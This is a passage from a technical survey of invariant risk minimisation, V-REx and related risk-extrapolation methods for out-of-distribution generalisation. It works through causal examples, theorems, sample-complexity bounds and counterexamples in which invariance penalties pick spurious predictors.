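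Requiring equal losses can also do harm. Suppose the label is always 1 when the input is 0, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability when the input is 1. The lowest possible squared loss is then $L_0 = 0$ for the first input and $L_1 = 0.25$ for the second. The model can equalise the losses only by raising $L_0$, which means predicting 0.5 for a label that is certain. V-REx penalises the difference in losses whether the higher loss comes from underfitting or from noisy labels.

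Another example from the same paper shows a benefit and a drawback of equalising risks under covariate shift. A model cannot distinguish class A inputs from class B inputs and can only choose how often to give each answer. Mistaking A for B incurs a loss of 4, and mistaking B for A a loss of 1. If 5% of inputs are A in one training environment and 10% in the other, both ERM and group DRO always answer B. This gives risks of 0.2 and 0.4 in the two training environments, but 4 in an environment where every input is A. The risks are equal only if the model answers A 80% of the time. The risk is then 0.8 for any mix of inputs, which is much lower than 4 but two to four times the ERM risk in training.

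### The three-variable example

In the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the noise in $Y$ differs between the training environments, with variances of 10 and 20. The two penalties rank the simple predictors in opposite ways:

| Predictor | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
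| $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Always zero | 20 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The V-REx objective is $30 + 25\beta$ for the causal predictor $X_1$ and 2 for the spurious predictor $X_2$. It is lower for $X_2$ at every penalty weight, and a larger weight only widens the difference. For a general predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the gap between the two risks is

$$10\left[(a + b - 1)^2 + (b - 1)^2\right],$$

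which is zero only at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, V-REx moves the weights from those of ERM to 0 and 1, removing what little use ERM made of the cause.

Extrapolation explains this result. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ rises from 10 to 20 between the training environments, so minimax REx with weights of $-1$ and 2 trains for an environment where the variance is 30. There, $X_1$ predicts $Y$ even less accurately, while $X_2$ is as close a copy of $Y$ as before. Group DRO trains for a variance of 20, because the second environment's risk is always at least as high as the first's. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) describes a more general setting in which minimising the worst squared error amounts to learning the regression function of the noisiest environment.

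V-REx can find the cause of $Y$ if the noise in $Y$ stays fixed across environments. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) uses the same three variables but fixes the variance of the noise in $Y$ at 1 and lets the noise in $X_2$ vary. Suppose $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The risk of $X_1$ is then 1 in both environments, while the risk of $X_2$ is 10 and 20 respectively. $X_1$ is the only predictor with the same risk in both.

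Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, work through the possible combinations. If there are many environments and the variances change independently, the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk is:

| What varies between environments | Equal-risk predictor |
|---|---|
| Noise in $X_2$, with or without the variance of $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
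| Noise in $Y$, with or without the variance of $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
| Noise in both $Y$ and $X_2$ | None |

IRM accepts $X_1$ in all these cases. If only the variance of $X_1$ changes, neither method rejects $X_2$, because ordinary regression on both variables has the same coefficients and the same risk in every training environment. The training data therefore contain no evidence that $X_2$ is unreliable.

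### Correcting for unequal noise

Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline, the variance of $Y$, from each environment's risk before comparing the risks, but this did not solve the problem. In the three-variable example, the variance is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, which are also the risks of the predictor that always outputs zero. After subtraction, that predictor has equal risks in the two environments, but the predictor that uses $X_1$ still does not.

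Another option is regret, a predictor's risk in an environment minus the lowest risk any predictor achieves there. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* points out that its regret objective does not depend on the noise variance. But in the three-variable example the best predictor in each environment uses $X_2$, so the regret of $X_1$ is 9.1 in the first environment and 19.0 in the second.

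The baseline that works is the variance of the noise in $Y$ given its causes, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Subtracting it from each environment's risk leaves $X_1$ with the lowest total risk among the predictors with equal adjusted risks. But estimating this noise from the data normally requires knowing the causes of $Y$, which the method was supposed to find.

Whether the choice of $X_2$ is a mistake depends on what changes after training. Eastwood and colleagues argue that equal risk is better if the goal is stable performance, because the risk of $X_1$ grows without limit as the noise in $Y$ grows. At a noise variance of 100, $X_1$ has a risk of 100 and $X_2$ still has a risk of 1. But if something other than $Y$ starts to determine $X_2$, the prediction from $X_2$ can be wrong by any amount, and this error cannot be predicted from the training risks.

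Krueger and colleagues assume that the mechanism producing $Y$, including its noise, stays the same across environments, and they do not consider this overly restrictive. The assumption may be reasonable for repeated experiments with the same instruments, but it is harder to justify for records in which measurement improves over the years or some seasons are less predictable than others. If such a record is divided into time slices, V-REx penalises even a correct model for its higher loss in the noisier slices. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, note that there is no guide to which of these penalties suits which problem. The three-variable example suggests checking whether the noise in the labels is about the same in every environment. If it is not, equal risk is poor evidence that a predictor is invariant.

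## Proofs that invariance can carry over to new environments

Proving that a predictor's invariance in training carries over to new environments requires two assumptions. The new environments may differ only in limited ways, and the training environments must vary enough to expose the spurious features. The proofs below differ mainly in the form these assumptions take.

### Which changes are allowed

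Arjovsky and colleagues describe the permitted changes with a structural equation model, in which one equation computes each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and each intervention produces an environment. If $\text{Pa}(Y)$ stands for the direct causes of the label, an intervention is valid when:

1. no variable becomes a direct or indirect cause of itself;
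2. $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \text{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{Pa}(Y)]$, so the expected label given its causes does not change;
3. the variance of $Y^e$ given $\text{Pa}(Y)$ stays within a finite range.

Condition 2 matters most. In the three-variable model, where $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, setting $X_2$ to a million or doubling the noise in $Y$ is valid. Changing the equation to $Y \leftarrow 2X_1 + \text{noise}$ or $Y \leftarrow X_1 + 3 + \text{noise}$ is not, even though $X_1$ is still the only cause. A predictor trained before such a change would be wrong afterwards, and the training data could not have shown this. The conditions therefore allow concept shift in the relation between the label and its effects, but not in the label's expected value given its causes.

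Arjovsky and colleagues state without proof that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and exactly when it predicts from the direct causes alone. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove part of this for squared loss. They assume that, given some features $\Phi^*(X)$, the label has the same mean and the same variance $\xi^2$ in every environment, and that in at least one environment the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In that environment, no predictor can have a risk below $\xi^2$. The predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi^*(X)]$ has a risk of $\xi^2$ in every environment, so its worst-case risk is as low as possible.

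Many different sets of variables can be invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) uses a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of the label $Y$ given the chosen variables to be the same in every environment. Under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects. The smallest of these sets contains only the direct causes. They all predict $Y$ equally well, because the other permitted variables add no information about $Y$ once the direct causes are known.

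### The linear theorem for IRM

It remains to show that invariance in the training environments implies invariance in all the others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for linear models. They assume that

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

Here $Z_1$ holds the causal features, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The other features, $Z_2$, may be correlated with $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon^e$ in any way. The model receives only $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and some linear map $\tilde{S}$ must recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The theorem does not require Gaussian data or a particular type of intervention.

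Let $d$ be the number of observed inputs, which may be larger than the number of causal features, and let the representation $\Phi$ be a $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r > 0$. The rank is the number of independent directions of the input that $\Phi$ keeps. The training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$ if there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and if, for every non-zero vector $x$,

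$$\dim \operatorname{span}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e \varepsilon^e\right]\right\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} > d - r.$$

In words, the theorem is that if the training environments differ from one another in enough independent directions, and one linear classifier on $\Phi$ is optimal in all of them, then it is optimal in every valid environment.

The proof is short. Let $v$ be the weights of the whole predictor, let $v^* = \tilde{S}^\top\gamma$ be the weights of the causal predictor, and let $x = v - v^*$. Substituting the equation for $Y$ into the least-squares condition gives

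$$\Phi\left(\mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e \varepsilon^e\right]\right) = 0$$

for every training environment. So $\Phi$ must send all the vectors in the brackets to zero. But a matrix of rank $r$ can only do this to a space of $d - r$ dimensions, and general position makes the vectors span more than that whenever $x$ is not zero. The only possibility left is $x = 0$, which means that the predictor is the causal one.

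For ten inputs, the numbers are:

| Rank $r$ | $d - r + d/r$ | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |

The term $d - r$ is needed because $d - r$ vectors cannot span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The extra $d/r$ allows the condition to hold for every $x$ at once.

A higher-rank representation keeps more of the input and needs fewer environments, but the rank is limited because an invariant representation has to discard every direction in which the input is correlated with the noise in the label. If five of the ten inputs are effects of the label, and their correlations with the noise vary independently between environments, the rank can be at most five.

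### How demanding general position is

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the set of matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ that violate the condition has measure zero, so environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely satisfy it. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* shows that the condition can hold even when all the inputs are bounded. Linear regression can still extrapolate from such data, because a line's values on a short interval determine its values everywhere. The training data don't determine the classifier in the same paper's linear classification problem, because many boundaries fit them perfectly.

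However, real environments may differ in only one respect, unlike environments drawn at random. The three-variable model has two inputs, so for a representation of rank 1 the theorem requires at least four environments in general position. Even forty environments would not meet this condition if they differed only in the variance $s$, because for $x = (1, 0)$ the vector in the condition is $(s, 0)$, and all forty vectors lie on the same line. Time slices from a single trend could fail in the same way. Yet with only two environments, $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the IRMv1 penalty in this model is zero only for the causal rule and the zero predictor. General position is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and two environments can be enough.

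Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 inputs, IRM recovered the causal weights from three environments more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction did, whereas the theorem would require 13 environments even with a representation of rank 10. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a tighter requirement for a linear classification model, where having more environments than spurious dimensions is both necessary and sufficient.

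### Nonlinear features

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend a similar argument to nonlinear features. Each environment adds a penalty that must be zero, which should remove one degree of freedom from the possible representations, so enough varied environments should leave only the invariant ones. But they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds, so the linear theorem does not cover the neural networks for which they designed IRM.

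Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a nonlinear result by assuming this step. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and allow every environment in which the distribution of the label given $X_1$ is the same. Everything else may change. Like *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, they define invariance by the whole distribution of the label and not only its mean. The representation and classifier may be any continuous functions. For squared loss, they assume that:

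1. every representation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others;
2. the training environments together cover every value of $X_1$;
3. the representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$;
4. the label has a continuous probability density given $X_1$, and this density also varies continuously with $X_1$.

Under these conditions, every solution of the IRM problem minimises the worst-case risk. The main step is to show that a continuous representation can be invariant across all these environments only if it is a function of $X_1$ alone. Given condition 1, the training environments then rule out any use of $X_2$. Of the remaining predictors, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$ has the lowest training risk, and it also has the lowest worst-case risk.

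For classification with cross-entropy loss, the fourth condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible for every value of $X_1$. Colored MNIST meets this condition if $X_1$ is the digit's shape, because its labels are noisy. A set of images with unambiguous labels would not meet it.

Conditions 2 and 3 are fairly easy to interpret, and one can meet condition 3 by making the representation large. Condition 1 is more difficult. General position provides it in the linear case, but Toyota and Fukumizu leave open when it holds in their more general setting. Their theorem also concerns exact solutions of the two-level problem, which IRMv1 only approximates. So the theorem shows that IRM has the right objective if the environments are informative enough, but it does not establish how many environments that takes.

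### Two theorems for equal risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains two theorems about predictors that "satisfy REx". Such a predictor has the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in every environment considered, and V-REx approaches it as the penalty weight goes to infinity. Both theorems assume that the input includes every direct cause of $Y$ and that the environments come from interventions on the inputs only, so the equation for $Y$, including its noise, stays fixed.

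They also assume that the loss left over when predicting from the true causal mechanism is the same for every input, which Krueger and colleagues call homoskedasticity. Colored MNIST satisfies this for the digit's shape, because every label is equally likely to be flipped. Without this condition, the causal rule can fail to satisfy REx. Suppose that $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and that the noise has variance 1 when $X_1$ is negative and 4 when it is positive. If $X_1$ is positive half the time, the causal rule has a risk of 2.5. If an intervention makes $X_1$ positive 90% of the time, the risk rises to 3.7. The equation for $Y$ is the same in both environments, but the causal rule's risks differ, so it does not satisfy REx.

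Noise that varies between inputs is a different problem from noise that varies between environments, as in the three-variable model. The REx theorems exclude both. IRM's definition of a valid intervention allows the noise variance to change, so the REx theorems cover fewer cases on this point.

The first theorem concerns linear models with Gaussian noise and squared error. If the environments include three interventions on each input variable, each setting it to a different constant, then a predictor that satisfies REx has exactly the causal coefficients.

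We can see why three are needed by taking the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the three-variable model and setting $X_2$ to a constant $x$. The risk is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - aX_1)^2\right] + b^2x^2.$$

The values $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ give the same risk for any $b$, so two interventions might not reveal that the predictor uses $X_2$. The risk at $x = 2$ is $3b^2$ higher, so all three risks can be equal only if $b = 0$. Three interventions on $X_1$ then show that $a = 1$ in the same way. In general, if the predictor has the wrong coefficient for a variable, the risk is a quadratic function of the value $x$ to which that variable is set. The proof starts with the last such variable in causal order, so that setting it does not affect the others. A quadratic can take the same value at two points at most, so equal risk under three interventions rules out a wrong coefficient.

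An experimenter may be able to set each variable to chosen values, but recorded data rarely contain such interventions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a linear result that replaces them with a condition on how varied the environments are. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the causal coefficients and those of the predictor, and let $N$ be the noise in $Y$. The predictor's risk minus that of the causal predictor is

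$$\delta^\top \mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right]\delta + 2\,\delta^\top\mathbb{E}\left[N^e X^e\right].$$

The variance of $N$ is the same in every environment, so the causal predictor has equal risks. A predictor with the lowest equal risk must therefore make this expression zero or negative, with the same value in every environment. The proof assumes that the environments vary enough that only $\delta = 0$ satisfies this. Two environments can be enough, as in the earlier version of the three-variable model with fixed noise in $Y$. But the condition is close to assuming the conclusion, and it does not specify how many environments are needed in general.

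The other theorem of Krueger and colleagues does not assume linearity. It requires a predictor that outputs a probability distribution over labels and a loss that only the true distribution minimises, such as cross-entropy. If the predictor satisfies REx over all possible interventions on the inputs, then for every input it outputs the distribution given by the causal mechanism of $Y$.

The causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment, because it is correct for every input and the equal-noise condition makes its loss the same for all inputs. Any other predictor with equal risks must differ from the mechanism at some input $x$, so it has a higher risk than the mechanism in the environment where an intervention always sets the input to $x$. Since neither predictor's risk changes between environments, the other predictor's risk is higher in all of them.

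The set of interventions in this theorem is infinite, and Krueger and colleagues present the theorem only as insight into how equal risk relates to causality. They add that even with all these environments, ERM would not generally find the causal mechanism, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each one. If nearly all the data came from the training environments of Colored MNIST, ERM would still use colour.

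### How much data IRM needs compared with ERM

All the results so far assume that we know the exact distribution in each environment. Ahuja and colleagues ask how many samples are enough. They compare ERM with a version of IRM that chooses the predictor with the lowest average training loss among those whose estimated penalty is at most $\epsilon$.

Under pure covariate shift, the two methods reach the same solution, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, as the data grow. The theorem requires that the inputs of each environment cover the whole input space and that the set of candidate models contains this solution. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1 - \delta$, choosing from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, the bounds on the total number of samples are

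$$\text{ERM: } \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad \text{IRM: } \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $L'$ are bounds on the loss and on its derivative in the IRMv1 penalty. The last term does not depend on the number of candidate models, so the other one dominates when that number is large enough. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, IRM then needs only about 4% more samples than ERM. There is little cost to using IRM in this case, but also no benefit.

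ERM and IRM differ when the input contains effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it. In the linear model from Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, ERM remains biased even with infinite data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the causal predictor if the number of samples is of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore means using 16 times as many samples. They use general position of degree 1, so $n$ inputs require $2n$ environments. With that many environments and $\epsilon$ set to a fixed fraction of the largest value the theorem allows, the number of samples grows as $n^2$ for a finite set of models.

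They extend this to labels that are polynomial functions of the causal features. With $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments required grows as $n^p$ and the number of samples as $n^{2p}$. A cubic function of ten inputs would therefore require roughly a thousand environments. These are upper bounds, and a particular problem may need far fewer. The linear theorem also excludes predictors whose weights are close to zero, so it does not rule out IRM settling on the zero predictor.

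### More environments or more samples

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* also gives a finite-sample guarantee for finding the direct causes of the label, if they stand out by a clear margin. One part of the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate variables. The larger part comes from estimating the distributions, so adding irrelevant candidates increases the total relatively little.

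Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers the trade-off between environments and samples for ERM in binary classification. According to Zheng, earlier bounds by Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) and by Dwork and colleagues (2026) favour more environments but assume that each has plenty of data. Zheng's criterion for the number of samples $N$ in each of $E$ environments has the form

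$$N \ge \frac{A}{E} + B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the tolerated error and $B$ also depends on the complexity of the model. With the constants from one of Zheng's illustrations and an error of 0.1, $A$ is about 921 and $B$ is 50. One environment would then need 971 samples, ten would need 142 each, and a hundred would need 59 each. Adding environments never brings the number below 50.

However, the proof assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment. This holds only if the pooled classifier is a best fit in every environment, which is unlikely when the environments differ in the way that invariance methods are meant to handle. Zheng's bound for new environments also includes a distance between the training and test distributions, which does not shrink as environments or samples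 are added. The paper has no experiments, so its criterion is best read as a suggestion that having many environments cannot make up for each one being very small.

### When ERM comes close to an invariant predictor

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large differences between training environments can make special penalties unnecessary. They prove that the ERM solution is an invariant predictor if the causal relation is linear and neither the environment nor any other variable in the input affects it. They concede that few real datasets meet these conditions. Their more general theorem cannot hold as stated, because it bounds the share of environments in which a predictor's error is at least some tolerance, and it allows a tolerance of zero, for which the share is always 1.

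Their example is more informative. It is the three-variable model with noise of variance $b$ in $Y$ and $c$ in $X_2$. Least squares gives the spurious feature $X_2$ the weight

$$\frac{b}{b + c},$$

which approaches zero as $c$ grows. For several environments of equal size, the same formula holds for the pooled data if $b$ and $c$ are averages. Zheng and Teng kept $b$ at 1 and compared three environments, with $c$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, with thirty environments, where $c$ ran from 1 to 30. The formula gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.33 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, and in their simulation ERM did come closer to the causal rule with thirty environments.

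They found a similar effect on Colored MNIST. With the usual training environments, where colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of images, ERM had a test accuracy of 28.3%. When they raised the second rate from 20% to 50%, ERM's accuracy rose to 49.5%. A model trained on greyscale images reached 64.5%.

But the difference between the environments probably did not cause these improvements, because ERM responds only to the pooled data. In the regression example, a single environment with $c = 15.5$ would give $X_2$ the same weight of 0.06 as the thirty environments do. On Colored MNIST, the change lowered the average reliability of colour from 85% to 70%, which is below the 75% reliability of shape. Two identical environments with 30% disagreement would have given ERM the same pooled distribution as one environment with 10% and one with 50%. ERM improves when the spurious feature is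 less reliable on average, and large differences between environments help only if they lower that average. IRM can use the difference itself, and its test accuracy in the same experiments rose from 15.2% to 57.4%.

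## Proofs that the penalties can choose the wrong predictor

An invariance penalty can favour a predictor that uses spurious features even when the environments are clearly separated and each one has unlimited data. In some of the known cases, the predictor satisfies the invariance condition exactly in training, so a better approximation to IRM would not help. In others, the penalty fails because IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling a predictor's output would lower the risk.

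### Too few environments for the spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study classification with labels $Y = \pm 1$ and the following data model:

$$Z_1 \mid Y \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad Z_2 \mid Y \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad X = f(Z_1, Z_2).$$

The label proportions are the same in every environment, as are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so $Z_1$ holds the invariant features. The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the spurious features $Z_2$ depend on the environment. The model receives only $X$, but $f$ loses no information, so $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ can in principle be recovered.

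When $f$ and the representation are linear and there are more environments than spurious dimensions, a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint does not use $Z_2$, except in degenerate cases. If the linear setting has no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses $Z_2$ also satisfies the constraint. IRM selects it over the best predictor based on $Z_1$ because its risk is strictly lower.

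To build such a predictor, one looks for a vector $p$ of length 1 and a number $c > 0$ such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment.}$$

This gives one equation per environment, so a solution exists if there are at least as many spurious dimensions as environments. With balanced labels, the log-odds of $Y = 1$ given the feature $p^\top Z_2$ are $2c\,p^\top Z_2$ in every training environment, so the same classifier on this feature is optimal in all of them.

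For example, suppose there is one invariant feature with mean $Y$ and two spurious features, all variances are 1, and the labels are balanced. The spurious features have means $3Y$ and $Y$ in one training environment, and $Y$ and $3Y$ in the other. Their sum has mean $4Y$ in both environments, and the training data contain no evidence that it is unreliable.

| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error if the spurious means change sign |
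|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Invariant feature and the sum | 0.1% | 99.0% |

The predictor in the last row is the linear IRM solution. It is also the ERM solution, because the two environments are mirror images. Its risk is the same in both environments, so it is also the V-REx solution for any penalty weight. A third environment in which both spurious features have mean $Y$ would rule it out, since their sum would have mean $2Y$ there.

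Rosenfeld and colleagues also simulated how many environments it takes before a predictor using only spurious features stops beating the invariant one. With randomly drawn means and unit variances, it took roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, that would be about 90 environments.

They then trained IRM on data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. With up to six environments, IRM generally did no better than ERM when the spurious correlations were reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Even with enough environments, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

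### Behaviour where there are almost no training data

For nonlinear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that follows two different rules:

1. Around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ for each training environment, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's values of $Z_2$.
2. If $Z_2$ lies in any of the balls, predict from $Z_1$ alone.
3. If it lies outside all of them, predict from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ with the weights that ERM would use.

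In high dimensions, the balls can contain almost all the training data. With unit variances, $d$ spurious dimensions and balls of radius $\sqrt{2d}$, the share of training data outside them is at most $e^{-d/8}$. For $d = 100$, this bound is about one example in 270,000.

Using the ERM rule barely raises the IRMv1 penalty because the penalty is the square of an average over the training data. Examples inside the balls contribute nothing to the average derivative, since the model's predictions there match the invariant predictor's. If a share $q$ of the data lies outside the balls, its contribution is roughly proportional to $q$, so the penalty is roughly proportional to $q^2$. If ERM predicts better on those examples, using its rule lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to $q$. For any fixed penalty weight, the reduction in risk exceeds the weighted penalty once $q$ is small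 enough. V-REx has the same problem, as the variance of the error rates is at most $q^2/4$.

Suppose there are ten training environments, and so twenty balls of radius 14.1. If the test mean $\mu_{\text{test}}$ is at distance 18 from the centre of every ball, fewer than 0.2% of test examples fall inside any of them. The predictor then acts like ERM on nearly all the test data. If the spurious correlations have also reversed strongly enough, and ERM's weights on $Z_2$ were useful in every training environment, the theorem gives an error rate of about 97% or more.

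This proves that a bad predictor can score well on the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. The exact IRM constraint would generally rule out this predictor, because Gaussian data have some density everywhere, which makes the penalty slightly positive. But if the training data never fell outside the balls, even the exact constraint would not restrict the predictor's behaviour there.

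Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. It would not work in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where all four combinations of shape and colour occur in every environment. It also does no harm if the test environment exactly reverses a training environment, with $\mu_{\text{test}} = -\mu_e$, because the test data then fall inside the existing balls.

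Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can guarantee generalisation only if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments, in which case they expect ERM to do just as well. The first claim is a fair reading of the theorem, but training data can cover all the inputs without covering all the environments. On Colored MNIST, for example, ERM fails even though the test inputs look like the training inputs. An invariance penalty can help in such cases.

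### When rescaling is too weak a test

Kamath and colleagues describe each two-bit environment by a pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the shape $X_1$ disagrees with the label $Y$, and $\beta_e$ is the probability that the colour $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$. Only $\beta_e$ changes between environments. In Colored MNIST, $\alpha = 0.25$, and IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight finds the same shape-only predictor as exact IRM.

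The result is different for $\alpha = 0.1$ and training environments with $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $\beta_e = 0.25$. Let the predictor be $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$. With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty in an environment is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a w_1 + b_e w_2.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves $2a w_1w_2 = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the zero predictor or the shape-only predictor with $w_1 = a$. The other is

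$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These extra solutions use colour but have zero penalty. Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper, contributed this derivation, which shows that they exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The problem therefore does not appear in Colored MNIST.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Risk, $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Risk, $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Risk, test with $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
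|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite penalty weight | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The risk is half the mean squared error. IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and increasing the penalty weight makes this worse. All the predictors except zero give the same class for every input, because shape has a larger weight than colour, so they differ only in their confidence.

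The penalty is zero because the IRMv1 predictor's errors cancel in the derivative. When shape and colour both indicate the label 1, the predictor outputs 0.96, which is above the expected label of 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates $-1$, it outputs 0.29, which is below the expected labels of 0.38 and 0.50. Since these errors cancel, multiplying every output by the same number does not lower the risk. Exact IRM rejects this predictor because it allows the classifier to adjust the two outputs separately.

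Adding more training environments with $\beta_e$ below about 0.28 would not change which predictor IRMv1 chooses. The derivative of the risk is linear in $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, it is zero at all of them. The same failure occurs with logistic loss when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

In this example, V-REx does not choose the wrong predictor, at least among weighted sums of shape and colour. Such a predictor can have equal risks across environments only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a = 1.25$, and the best predictor with equal risks uses only shape.

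Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these rates. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, although the theory predicts a higher one. A network may not reach the minimum of the objective, so the example is better evidence about the objective than about how much harm it does in practice. The disadvantage of IRMv1 was easier to see when they used a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

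### Several invariant predictors

Even exact IRM can choose badly when more than one predictor is invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, $X_1$ takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1 equally often in every environment. $X_2$ takes the values $-1$ and 1 with probability $1/3 - \theta$ each and is otherwise 0, where $\theta$ varies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. They arrange the labels so that in every environment

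$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1] = 0.3X_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_2] = 0.3X_2.$$

Both $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are therefore invariant predictors, but no useful invariant predictor combines the two features. The risk of $0.3X_1$ is always 0.47, while the risk of $0.3X_2$ is $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses $0.3X_2$. But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ is almost always 0, and the risk of this predictor approaches that of always outputting zero.

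The relation between $X_2$ and the label has not changed, so this failure comes from the selection rule, not from IRMv1's approximation. Requiring the joint distribution of the label and the chosen features to be the same in every environment would rule out $X_2$, but no predictor could meet this requirement if the label proportions differed between environments.

Kamath and colleagues also asked when invariance in training implies invariance elsewhere, if a parameter $\theta$ determines the environment. A distribution that changes continuously with $\theta$ does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, only the reliability of colour changes while $\theta$ is below $1/4$, and only the reliability of shape changes above it. Even with infinitely many training environments below $1/4$, shape would wrongly appear to be invariant for every $\theta$.

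A guarantee is possible if the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, meaning that their values on any short interval determine their values everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant in the exact sense. For the rescaling test used in IRMv1, the proof requires a whole range of environments, and the predictors identified can still include some that use colour, as in the two-bit example.

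### Adding an information bottleneck

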